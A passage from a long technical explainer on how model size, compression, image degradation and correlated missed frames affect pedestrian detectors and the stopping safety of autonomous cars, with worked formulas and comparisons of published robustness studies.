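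Binarisation is the extreme case, in which each weight keeps only its sign, so weights of 0.30 and 0.01 both become +1. If the inputs to a layer are also +1 or −1, the chip can compare signs and count matches instead of multiplying. With m matches among n inputs, the sum of the products is 2m − n. For a 3 by 3 filter with six matches, the sum is 12 − 9 = 3. The unit then compares the sum with a threshold to produce an output of +1 or −1. During training, developers usually keep a full-precision copy of the weights, because small corrections would otherwise be lost in rounding.

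### Two networks, the same street photographs

*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (Mali, 2026) tests capacity directly by giving a weak and a strong network the same images. Mali built a unit that sits beside a camera and decides whether each frame shows a zebra crossing. The unit shrinks the frame to 80 by 60 grey pixels and runs a binarised network with 93,408 one-bit weights, which fit into 11.4 kilobytes.

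This binarised network classified 79.1 per cent of 115 street photographs correctly. It missed 11 of the 67 crossings and reported 13 that were not there. ResNet-18, a full-precision network with 18 layers, classified 95.7 per cent correctly from the same 80 by 60 images. The small images must therefore have contained enough information for most of the decisions that the binarised network got wrong, so poor input cannot explain the gap of almost 17 points.

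With so few photographs, the binarised network's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Mali attributes the gap to binarisation, but ResNet-18 is also deeper and has more than 11 million weights, so the test shows the effect of a large difference in overall capacity and cannot isolate the effect of precision. The networks also only had to give a yes-or-no answer for the whole image, which is easier than finding each pedestrian.

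The figure of 95.7 per cent appears again in the paper with a different meaning. The unit can also respond "not sure", which it did for 60 per cent of the street photographs. When it gave an answer, it was right 95.7 per cent of the time.

Mali also reduced the contrast of the street photographs to that of the unit's cheap camera, and the binarised network's accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent. Stretching the contrast before processing brought it back to 78.3 per cent. The choice of network therefore mattered somewhat more on these photographs than this loss of contrast.

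The weaker network is faster. The unit takes 34.0 milliseconds per decision, less than the 37.5 milliseconds between camera frames. ResNet-18 took 56.4 milliseconds on one thread of a laptop processor and 42.5 on 16 threads, both too slow to process every frame.

### What pruned networks forget

According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, with most of the loss concentrated in a few classes and unusual examples. In 2021, however, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some methods that search for a good small network within a large one produced compact classifiers with similar accuracy on clean images and equal or better accuracy on corrupted ones. More traditional pruning methods did not achieve this combination.

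The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of images and different pruning methods. Newer work suggests that the losses Hooker and colleagues found are common but their size depends heavily on the pruning method. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested classifiers for medical images. Pruning generally reduced accuracy earlier and more severely on rare diseases than on common ones, whatever the dataset, architecture or pruning method. The paper suggests that a network learns common diseases through many overlapping features and rare ones through only a few, which pruning can easily remove. SNIP, a method that keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, preserved accuracy on individual diseases much better than removing the weights with the smallest absolute values.

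Some of the damage from pruning is avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* studied small networks that detect computer intrusions from tables of numbers. It attributes most of the damage to a layer-by-layer pruning method that removes too much of the first layer, and a smaller part to the loss of capacity itself.

*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) tested a different kind of compression, which saves computation by discarding half of the image patches that CLIP processes. It measured accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst. Five of six standard methods reduced this accuracy by no more than about 7 per cent of its original value, and two methods slightly improved it on average. The two worst methods in the study reduced it by 37 and 32 per cent.

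Han and colleagues' study of LiDAR detectors shows how easily a change in training can look like a benefit of compression. They corrupted laser scans with artificial rain, snow, noise, and missing or extra points. They then built a narrower PointRCNN that also processes fewer points, and trained it on clean and corrupted scans, starting with the scans that corruption affected least. For cars in the KITTI dataset, the average precision of the different versions was:

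| Version of PointRCNN | Clean scans | Corrupted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, as released | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| Full size, retrained with corrupted scans | 80.0 | 64.7 |
| Full size, retrained in the special order | 82.1 | 67.1 |
| Narrower, trained in the special order | 80.0 | 64.4 |
| Channels pruned | 77.8 | 56.8 |
| Individual weights pruned | 62.8 | 49.2 |

The narrower detector scored 3.3 points higher than the released detector on corrupted scans and less than a point lower on clean ones. But the full-size detector with the same training order outscored the narrower one by 2.8 points on corrupted scans and 2.1 points on clean ones. The improvement therefore came from the training, and the smaller size reduced accuracy somewhat, but it also cut the time per scan by 20 per cent and memory use by 54 per cent.

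The effect of channel pruning varied by type of road user. In SECOND, another LiDAR detector, it lowered the score on clean scans by 2.8 points for cars, 7.4 for pedestrians and 22.0 for cyclists. In PointRCNN, however, pruning raised the pedestrian score by 2.5 points. Han and colleagues give no pedestrian or cyclist scores for a retrained full-size detector, so retraining may explain part of these differences.

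### When a smaller network does as well

Several recent comparisons seem to contradict the claim that less capacity means more error. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) tested YOLO detectors of several generations and sizes on photographs of workshop tools. On undistorted images, the best and worst detectors differed by only 2.26 points of mAP. Training data mattered far more. Expanding the training set from 439 photographs to 12,292 by adding altered copies raised each generation's average score by 18 to 23 points.

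The tool photographs all used one fixed camera position, a smooth background and even light. On COCO, whose scenes are far more varied, the gap between the best and worst detectors was 21.03 points. The smallest and largest versions of YOLOv10 were almost equal on the tools but more than 20 points apart on COCO. Niżeniec and colleagues' conclusion that large models are not much more precise holds only for the easy task of detecting tools. A street with distant and partly hidden people is more like the COCO scenes than like the tool photographs.

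Scarce training data can also remove the advantage of size. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained YOLO11 detectors to find rooftop solar panels in images of Madagascar. The smallest version had the second-highest accuracy, though its lead over the sizes it beat was within the variation between training runs. Improving image resolution helped most. In *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026), the largest YOLO26 took more than four times as long as the small version on orchard images but did not outline objects more accurately.

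These results fit the three-part formula. On the workbench, even a small network can represent a nearly ideal function, and in Madagascar the number of examples or the resolution probably limited performance. Reducing capacity raises error most reliably when the networks belong to the same family and are trained on the same data, and the task is too hard for the smaller one. Otherwise, a network with fewer parameters is not necessarily a weaker model.

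### Easy pictures that large models misread

Even the largest models make mistakes on clear images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. They attribute 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23 per cent.

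That 73 per cent covers both weak and strong models. It is based on labels from another AI model, although a second AI judge's labels gave 72 per cent. Images accompanied 58 per cent of the questions, so visual errors had more opportunities to occur. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often models misread everyday pictures.

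The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The main score is the share of groups in which a model answers every version correctly on all four attempts. On the visual groups, scores ranged from 4.1 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, to 90.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's larger models usually did better than its smaller ones, but Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 77.3 per cent and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 69.9 per cent, though this difference is within the margin of error.

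A model can also use more computation without having more parameters, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its score on visual tasks only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Kelly and colleagues conclude that better reliability requires stronger visual perception as well as more reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

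In these models, extra computation cannot recover a detail that the early layers have discarded. The same may be true of a car's pedestrian detector, though it has to be far smaller and does not answer questions in words.

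## Whether poor images hurt weak models more

A carmaker that has room only for a small network already accepts more errors on clear days. It also needs to know whether fog or darkness will cost the small network more than a large one. "Weak models suffer more from poor images" can mean that the weak model:

- makes more errors than the strong one on poor images,
- loses more points of its score when the images get worse, or
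- loses a larger share of its score.

A weak model by definition scores lower than a strong one on good images. If it also loses more points on poor images, it loses a larger share of its score, and if it loses a larger share, it ends up with the lower score. The reverse does not hold, because a weak model may do worse on poor images only because it was already worse on good ones.

Relative robustness measures the share that a model keeps:

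R = 1 − (clean score − degraded score) / clean score = degraded score / clean score

In the earlier invented example, a strong detector found 95 of 100 pedestrians by day and 85 by night, and a weak one found 90 and 70. Their relative robustness, the share of the daytime score kept at night, is 0.89 and 0.78, so the weak detector does worse in all three senses, even though darkness tripled the misses of both. Relative robustness is therefore a different measure from the ratio by which errors grow.

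Researchers don't use these words consistently. Niżeniec and colleagues calculate "robustness" as the number of points lost. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "relative robustness" for the accuracy a technique adds to a model on changed images.

### What clean accuracy already predicts

Taori and colleagues give an example of two classifiers. One falls from 80 to 75 per cent when the images change, and the other from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as:

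ρ = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on clean images)

Here β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy usually reach on changed images. If β were 80 per cent at 90 per cent clean accuracy, the second classifier would have an effective robustness of −4 points.

In tests of 204 ImageNet classifiers, changing the architecture rarely made a model much more robust than its accuracy on clean images predicted. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main way to exceed that prediction, though it did not always help. These results are for new photographs, not degraded copies of old ones.

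*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) included tests on artificially degraded images. It used the function Φ⁻¹ to convert each accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. On this scale, a straight line relating accuracy on clean images to accuracy in fog explained 99 per cent of the variation in fog accuracy among 790 classifiers. For ordinary Gaussian noise, a line explained only 44 per cent, so two classifiers that were equally accurate on clean images could differ widely on noisy ones.

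Their mathematical explanation uses two bell curves, like the example with one number per image. For simple yes-or-no classifiers with many numbers per input, it gives approximately:

Φ⁻¹(degraded accuracy) = s · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

The slope s is the factor by which the degradation multiplies the signal, divided by the factor by which it multiplies the noise. Doubling the noise makes s equal to 0.5, and multiplying it by ten makes s equal to 0.1. For a strong and a weak classifier, the formula gives:

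| Noise | Strong: accuracy | Weak: accuracy | Strong: points lost | Weak: points lost | Strong: share kept | Weak: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 84.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Doubled | 84.1% | 69.1% | 13.6 | 15.0 | 86% | 82% |
| Ten times | 57.9% | 54.0% | 39.8 | 30.1 | 59% | 64% |

With doubled noise, the weak classifier loses more percentage points and a larger share of its accuracy. With ten times the noise, the strong one loses more by both measures but is still slightly more accurate. Which model suffers more can therefore depend on how badly the images are damaged. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of real classifiers by accuracy lost also varied with the type and strength of the alteration. Larger models were more robust in its tests, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

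Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a similar split in 2019. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet under all 15 corruptions, but its error rate rose slightly more from its level on clean photographs. On average, the rise was 105 per cent of AlexNet's. AlexNet still lost a larger share of its accuracy, because its clean accuracy was 56.5 per cent and ResNet-50's was 76.1. Among newer networks, larger versions lost fewer points. Their average rise in errors, as a percentage of AlexNet's, fell from 92.8 to 84.6 between a smaller and a larger DenseNet, and from 88.6 to 80.1 between two sizes of ResNeXt.

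### Six families of detectors on the same photographs

The most direct evidence for detectors comes from Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*. They tested more than 40 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that a user names in words. The families were GLIP, GLEE, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, RegionCLIP and YOLO-World. Each version processed the same COCO photographs, clean and degraded in three ways:

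- For pixelation, they halved the image's width and height several times and then enlarged it to its original size. Three halvings reduce 640 by 480 pixels to 80 by 60.
- For turbulence, they imitated the wavering of hot air.
- For motion blur, they imitated movement during the exposure.

Larger detectors generally kept a larger share of their scores on degraded images. On COCO, the correlation between size and relative robustness was 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur. The correlations were slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.72, on LVIS, which uses the same photographs but labels 1,203 object categories instead of 80. The amount of training data correlated less strongly with robustness, at 0.35 to 0.42 on COCO. Because the larger detectors often had different designs too, these correlations do not prove that adding parameters makes a detector more robust.

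Two pairs from the pixelation test show how the three claims can come apart:

| Detector | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World S | 37.5 | 5.3 | 32.2 | 14% |
| YOLO-World XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 34.9 | 27% |
| GLEE-Lite | 42.6 | 23.0 | 19.6 | 54% |
| GLEE-Pro | 50.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 88% |

The larger YOLO-World model lost more points than the smaller one but kept almost twice as large a share of its original score. GLEE-Pro lost less than GLEE-Lite, both in points and as a share of its original score. However, the two GLEE models also have different backbones, the main image network that supplies features to the rest of the detector. GLEE-Lite uses a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, while GLEE-Pro uses EVA-02, a transformer in which distant parts of the image can exchange information.

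Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness. Detectors with similar backbones usually kept similar shares, even when their other parts and training differed. Robustness rose from ResNet backbones to Swin-T, a transformer with 27 million parameters, and again to Swin-B, with 87 million, but rose little after that. Swin-L, with 195 million parameters, and EVA-02, with 303 million, have the same number of layers and were about equally robust to turbulence and motion blur. Pathak and colleagues infer that depth and type of backbone matter more than size once a model is large.

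The comparison between Swin-L and Swin-T is limited evidence for the role of depth, because Swin-L is deeper but also has seven times as many parameters. Pixelation is an exception to the levelling off. With pixelated images, GLEE-Plus, which uses Swin-L, kept 82 per cent of its score after the first stage of training and 70 per cent after the last, while GLEE-Pro kept 88 and 84 per cent.

In a few cases, the model with the better clean score did worse on the degraded images. Turbulence lowered GLEE-Plus from 44.0 to 28.3 and GLEE-Pro from 50.8 to 27.3. Pixelation lowered YOLO-World L from 45.4 to 10.1 and the larger X version from 46.7 to 9.6. The degraded scores in each pair differ by a point or less, so these are near ties, but they show that a clear lead on clean images can disappear.

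A detector can also keep a high share of its score and still be poor. One version of FIBER, further trained on a different task, fell from 15.5 to 10.9 under pixelation, keeping 70 per cent of its score. The original fell from 49.5 to 30.8, keeping only 62 per cent, but scored far higher both with and without pixelation. Pathak and colleagues warn that scores close to random guessing can inflate relative robustness.

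They also plotted the features inside several backbones and found that clean and heavily pixelated images formed separate groups in the early layers but overlapped more in the deeper ones. Dodge and Karam had seen the opposite in VGG-16, where blur changed the last convolutional layer much more than the first. The two studies used different networks and degradations, and both compared features by eye, so they do not establish a general rule about which layers are affected most.

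Pathak and colleagues then tried to make a small detector, GLIP-T, more robust without enlarging it much. They left its original weights unchanged and added 2.4 million trainable parameters to its backbone, increasing the model's size by about 1 per cent. The new parameters adjusted the backbone's features and let its layers exchange information. After training on BDD100K driving images, the detector's mAP on artificially foggy street scenes rose from 21.4 to 28.2, compared with 26.9 when all 232 million original parameters were retrained. Some of the gain may come from learning about roads in general, because the training images included clear weather and the test did not measure the change on clear versions of the same scenes.

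### Does size help elsewhere?

Niżeniec and colleagues distorted COCO images and their photographs of workshop tools. On COCO, smaller YOLO detectors started with lower scores and lost more points than larger ones, so they also lost a larger share of their scores and ended lower. The smallest detectors were also the least robust on the tool photographs. The differences between YOLO generations were minimal on both datasets.

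The resizing method affected scores far more than the choice of generation. Detectors need images of a fixed size, and YOLO software normally shrinks them by bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. Area interpolation averages all the old pixels that the new one covers. On tool photographs with strong noise, the five generations had average scores of 21.8 to 29.4 with bilinear interpolation and 74.6 to 79.5 with area interpolation. They scored 80.1 to 81.8 on undistorted photographs, so area interpolation avoided most of the loss. It works better because random errors partly cancel when averaged. Averaging nine pixels with independent noise, for example, reduces the noise to a third.

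*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared how 1,174 image classifiers ranked before and after Gaussian noise was added. Input resolution and patch size mattered much more than model size. Patches are the squares into which a vision transformer divides an image. A transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels held its rank better than a similar one with patches of 16 by 16, and higher resolution tended to make networks more vulnerable to noise. A small network with large patches may therefore be hurt less by noise than a larger network with small patches, though large patches could make distant pedestrians harder to find.

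*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger versions of CLIP were generally less robust than smaller ones. It measured robustness by how much a model's internal representation of an image changes when the image is altered. Such a change does not necessarily cause a wrong answer, so the result does not show that larger versions make more errors on poor images.

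Tests on real photographs also give a mixed picture. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected internet images of COCO's object categories, including photographs taken in rain, snow and fog. For these detectors, they fitted a version of effective robustness:

ER = mAP on the new images − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

Their new images also include sketches, cartoons and tattoos, so ER covers much more than image quality. The bad-weather photographs are more relevant to driving. With a 50-layer ResNet backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on COCO and 25.1 in bad weather. With 101 layers, it scored 39.4 and 30.3, so the weaker version lost more points and a larger share of its score. But a more elaborate neck, the part that combines features from different layers, raised the 50-layer detector's COCO score to 38.0 and lowered its bad-weather score to 23.8. Mao and colleagues found, as Pathak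 and colleagues later did, that the backbone affects robustness more than the other parts of a detector.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors on driving images and reports the percentage of the clear-weather mAP@50 that each one lost:

| Detector | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| YOLO11m | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.2% | 16.1% |
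| DETR | 35.4% | 24.4% |

YOLOv8n is the smallest version of its generation, and YOLO11m is a medium-sized version of a later one. YOLOv8n lost a larger share of its performance than YOLO11m in rain but a slightly smaller share in snow. The differences between designs were greater than the difference between these two sizes. All four detectors lost little or nothing in fog, and night caused the largest losses overall.

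### Testing the simulation formula

For their simulations, Yang and colleagues needed an exact version of ε = g(Q, D), and they chose:

ε = α(1 − Q) / D

They set α to 1, D to 1 for the car's network and 5 for the base station's, and Q to 0.05 for a bad image. The formula then gives an error rate of 95 per cent for the car's network and 19 per cent for the base station's. They use the formula only for simulation, so evidence against the formula would not refute the trend they assert.

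The formula predicts no errors when Q is 1, however weak the model, but none of the detectors that Pathak and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score on clean photographs. The formula also predicts that the ratio between two models' errors doesn't change with image quality, because α and 1 − Q cancel and leave only the ratio of the two values of D. In the simulation, the car's network makes five times as many errors as the base station's at every level of quality below perfect.

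The pixelation results allow a rough test. Since mAP is not an accuracy, 100 − mAP is only a stand-in for error, but it gives these ratios of the smaller model's error to the larger one's:

| Pair | Clean images | Pixelated images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World S and XL | 62.5 / 52.5 = 1.19 | 94.7 / 87.4 = 1.08 |
| GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Pro | 57.4 / 49.2 = 1.17 | 77.0 / 55.3 = 1.39 |

The ratio shrinks for YOLO-World and grows for GLEE. No fixed value of D for each model can produce either change.

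The relationship that Miller and colleagues derived is more realistic because it allows errors on clean images and because the ratio between the models' errors shrinks as the images get worse. In the example with two classifiers, the weak one makes about 7 times as many errors as the strong one on the original inputs, 1.9 times as many with doubled noise and 1.1 times as many with ten times the noise. The ratio also shrinks for YOLO-World but not for GLEE, probably because GLEE's two backbones differ in robustness by more than their scores on clean images would predict.

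The simulated benefit of sending difficult images to a base station is largest for the worst images, because the formula keeps the stronger network's advantage at a factor of five. If that factor instead approaches one as images become almost useless, sending them takes time and brings very little benefit.

### Why all models fail when no information is left

If fog turned every photograph into the same plain grey rectangle, a network without random steps would give the same answer every time, whatever its size. In a test with 16 equally common categories, that answer would be right for one photograph in 16. Every such network would therefore have an error of 93.75 per cent, which is the lowest possible error (the Bayes error) on these images. A detector would also have to place a box correctly by chance, so its mAP would fall close to zero.

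The gap between two models can widen and then close as image quality falls. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkness test on SARD, three detectors performed almost equally on clean images, differed by up to 23.5 points with a third of the light, and were equal again at the darkest level, where none found anybody. Testing only the clean and darkest images would have missed this difference.

At this extreme, the weaker classifier can even have the higher relative robustness. When two classifiers both fall to 6.25 per cent accuracy, they are equally useless on those images, but one that started at 50 per cent has kept an eighth of its score, while one that started at 90 per cent has kept only about a fourteenth.

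Networks can also do no better than guessing while an image still contains useful information. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested three networks and small groups of people on 16 object categories. As the images got worse, people continued to use all 16 categories about equally, but the networks increasingly favoured a few. In strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

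Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of ResNet-50 on different kinds of noise. One copy, trained on images with random black and white pixels, did no better than guessing on images where every pixel's brightness varied at random. Another copy, trained on that second kind of noise, recognised objects in it better than people did. If a small and a large detector both miss a pedestrian at night, the person may still be visible in the image, and both detectors may have the same gap in their training.

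## How missed frames become a missed pedestrian

A car approaching a pedestrian records dozens of images of the same person, and one missed frame rarely matters. Misses become dangerous when they last until the car is too close to stop. The error rate for single images therefore does not directly give the collision rate.

### How distance shrinks a pedestrian

A person's height in the image, h, depends on their real height H, their distance d and the camera's focal length f, measured in pixels:

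h = f · H / d

With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the formula gives:

| Distance | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 102 pixels | 60 pixels |
| 50 m | 51 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 100 m | 26 pixels | 15 pixels |

Doubling the distance halves the height and leaves a quarter of the pixels. In fog, the person also loses contrast with distance.

Degradation also harms detection more for small objects. On pixelated COCO photographs, Pathak and colleagues found that detectors kept a larger share of their scores for large objects (at least 96 by 96 pixels) than for small ones (32 by 32 or less). How much the objects overlapped hardly affected that share. If a person's box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, an adult in front of this camera is large only within about 17 metres and small beyond about 50.

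A pedestrian's height in pixels depends on the camera as well as the distance. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, calculated this height for two thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. At 50 metres, an adult is 28.8 pixels tall on the first camera and 40.8 on the second, and a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels on the first and 23.3 on the second. More than 35 per cent of the people annotated in their road images are no taller than 29 pixels.

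The formula can also be reversed to estimate distance from height. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) do this with an assumed height of 1.83 metres, then compare the result with a second distance cue to find partly hidden people. A system that relied on the height cue alone would estimate that a one-metre-tall child standing 20 metres away was almost 37 metres away.

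### Whom current detectors miss

Detectors miss partly hidden pedestrians much more often than fully visible ones. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, on KITTI, a set of German driving images. The model missed 3 per cent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of largely hidden ones. The CityPersons detectors that Feifel and colleagues list have log-average miss rates of 5.8 to 7.3 per cent for people who are at least 90 per cent visible and 8.0 to 13.4 per cent for those who are 65 to 90 per cent visible.

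Small detectors still miss many people in a single image. The lightweight crowd detector in *DensePed-Lite* (2026) has a recall of 52.9 per cent and a precision of 79.7 per cent on CityPersons.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors missed significantly more people when any joint of the body was hidden. Miss rates were also higher for people side-on to the camera and for people standing with their legs together, as pedestrians waiting at a crossing often do.

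*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest comparison of detection by day and at night. It tested eight detectors on street images from four datasets, counting only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and fully or almost fully visible. On average, the detectors missed 18.8 per cent of adults by day and 37.7 per cent at night.

Individual detectors varied widely around the averages. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector with a large backbone, rose from 4.5 to 6.8 per cent. That of PRNet, a pedestrian detector with a smaller backbone, rose from 34.8 to 72.6 per cent. The two also differ in design and training, so backbone size may not explain the difference. Li, Chen and colleagues did not compare false alarms, and a detector can lower its miss rate by accepting more of them.

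A detector can also lose accuracy in an unfamiliar city. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI. Its mAP@50 was 0.88 on KITTI but only 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images.

### How far a car travels before it stops

Suppose the car starts braking t seconds after the camera records the decisive image. At speed v, it covers a distance of v·t in that time. If it then slows down at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2. The total stopping distance is therefore:

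d = v·t + v² / (2a)

The table assumes a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road or 3 on a slippery one. It also shows how tall an adult at that distance would appear in the 1,500-pixel camera's image.

| Speed | Dry road | Adult's height | Slippery road | Adult's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 279 pixels | 16 m | 162 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 123 pixels | 39 m | 65 pixels |
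| 70 km/h | 37 m | 69 pixels | 73 m | 35 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 37 pixels | 142 m | 18 pixels |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h more than triples the stopping distance on a dry road. At 100 km/h, the car must detect people less than 50 pixels tall in the image. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons leaves out people this small.

Feifel and colleagues' figure of 22 metres at 30 km/h is higher than either value in the table because they assume a slippery road and a delay of 0.4 seconds, then add a 2-metre margin and 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. Arbez and colleagues are less cautious, estimating that a car at 100 km/h must detect people at about 50 metres if its braking system reacts almost instantly. A delay of half a second would add 14 metres.

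### Waiting for three detections in a row

A car that braked for every detection would often brake when no one was there, so suppose its system waits until it has detected a person in three consecutive frames. Let p be the per-frame recall, the chance of detecting the person in any one frame, and assume for now that detections in different frames are independent.

Let E(k) be the average number of frames needed for k detections in a row. The system first needs k − 1 in a row, and then one more frame. With probability p, that frame completes the run. Otherwise the count starts again from zero:

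E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E(k), so E(k) = [E(k − 1) + 1] / p

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives E(3) = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³. At 10 frames a second and 50 km/h, the results are:

| Per-frame recall | Average frames | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.37 s | 5 m |
| 0.5 | 14 | 1.4 s | 19 m |

The car needs another 21 metres to stop on a dry road, so on average the first usable frame must come when the pedestrian is about 26 metres away if recall is 0.9, and about 40 metres away if recall is 0.5. The detector with the lower recall has to start detecting the pedestrian when they appear about two thirds as tall in the image.

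Some waits are longer than the average. With a recall of 0.5, there is a 21 per cent chance that the car will travel 28 metres, or 20 frames, without three detections in a row. With a recall of 0.9, the chance of waiting more than 10 frames is about 0.5 per cent.

### When every frame fails for the same reason

Real frames are not independent, because a dark coat is still dark a tenth of a second later and dirt stays on the lens. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.9 for the half of pedestrians who wear light clothes and 0.1 for the half who wear dark ones. Its average recall is 0.5, as in the example, but the system needs an average of 3.7 frames to confirm a person in light clothes and 1,110 frames, or almost two minutes, to confirm one in dark clothes.

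A benchmark that contains only one image of each person cannot show whether a detector keeps missing the same people. A recall of about 50 per cent, like that of *DensePed-Lite* on CityPersons, could mean that the detector would find each person in about half of the frames, or that it would find about half of the people in every frame and the rest in none.

Assuming that misses in different frames are independent can make a system look much safer than it is. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is right in 99 per cent of frames and processes 20 frames a second. If misses are independent and a crash requires one full second of them, its probability is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. If each miss instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the overall miss rate is still 1 per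 cent, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740.

Innes and Ramamoorthy's simulation is more realistic than their example because the chance of detection depends on how far away and how hidden an obstacle is. They estimated a crash probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵ for a car following another that brakes suddenly. They acknowledge that their model omits weather and time of day, which can affect every frame of an approach.

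Short-lived correlation between frames is not always harmful. If each frame had a 90 per cent chance of repeating the previous frame's result, detections as well as misses would come in runs, and the average wait at a recall of 0.5 would fall from 14 frames to about 11. Correlation becomes a serious problem when the cause of the misses lasts for the whole approach to the pedestrian.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found, in simulations of a car following another vehicle, that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 per cent and then levelled off.

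*The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes that safety engineers estimate the probability of dangerous sequences of errors separately for each driving condition. The formula that relates single-frame errors to these sequences in dry weather may not be valid in rain.

### What tracking can and cannot recover

A tracker links detections of the same person across frames. In a common design, it predicts where each known person will be in the next frame, matches that prediction to a nearby detection, and updates its estimate of the person's position and speed. If no detection matches, it can keep the predicted position for a while. This bridges short gaps, such as when someone walks behind a lamp post.

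*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a limit on consecutive missed frames for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With independent frames and a recall of 0.5, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 1 in 16,384. A run of 14 misses is certain if the detector cannot find the vehicle at all in the prevailing light.

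At 10 frames a second, a tracker with this limit could bridge a gap of up to 0.9 seconds, but its prediction may be wrong by then. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second stops just after the last detection, the predicted position is 1.35 metres off after 0.9 seconds. Keeping predictions for longer would bridge longer gaps, but it would also make the car react to people who have already left the road.

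Tracking also depends on earlier detections. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) fills in a missing box by extending a line through earlier boxes, which requires at least two detections. In one real sequence, the detector first found a pedestrian about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, then lost the person at about 2.25 seconds. A tracker might fill that gap, but it could not fill in the frames missed before the first detection.

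Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues examined 142 pedestrian tracks in driving videos. In 17 of them, the detector missed the person or placed the bounding box badly less than two seconds before a possible collision. The researchers wanted a variety of errors to study, so they used a detector that was not especially accurate. We can therefore infer little about production cars from this share.

### Why the errors have unequal costs

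How readily a car should brake depends on how much worse a miss is than needless braking. Let p now be the probability that a person is in the car's path. The expected cost of not braking is p times the cost of a miss, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Braking is the better choice when:

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

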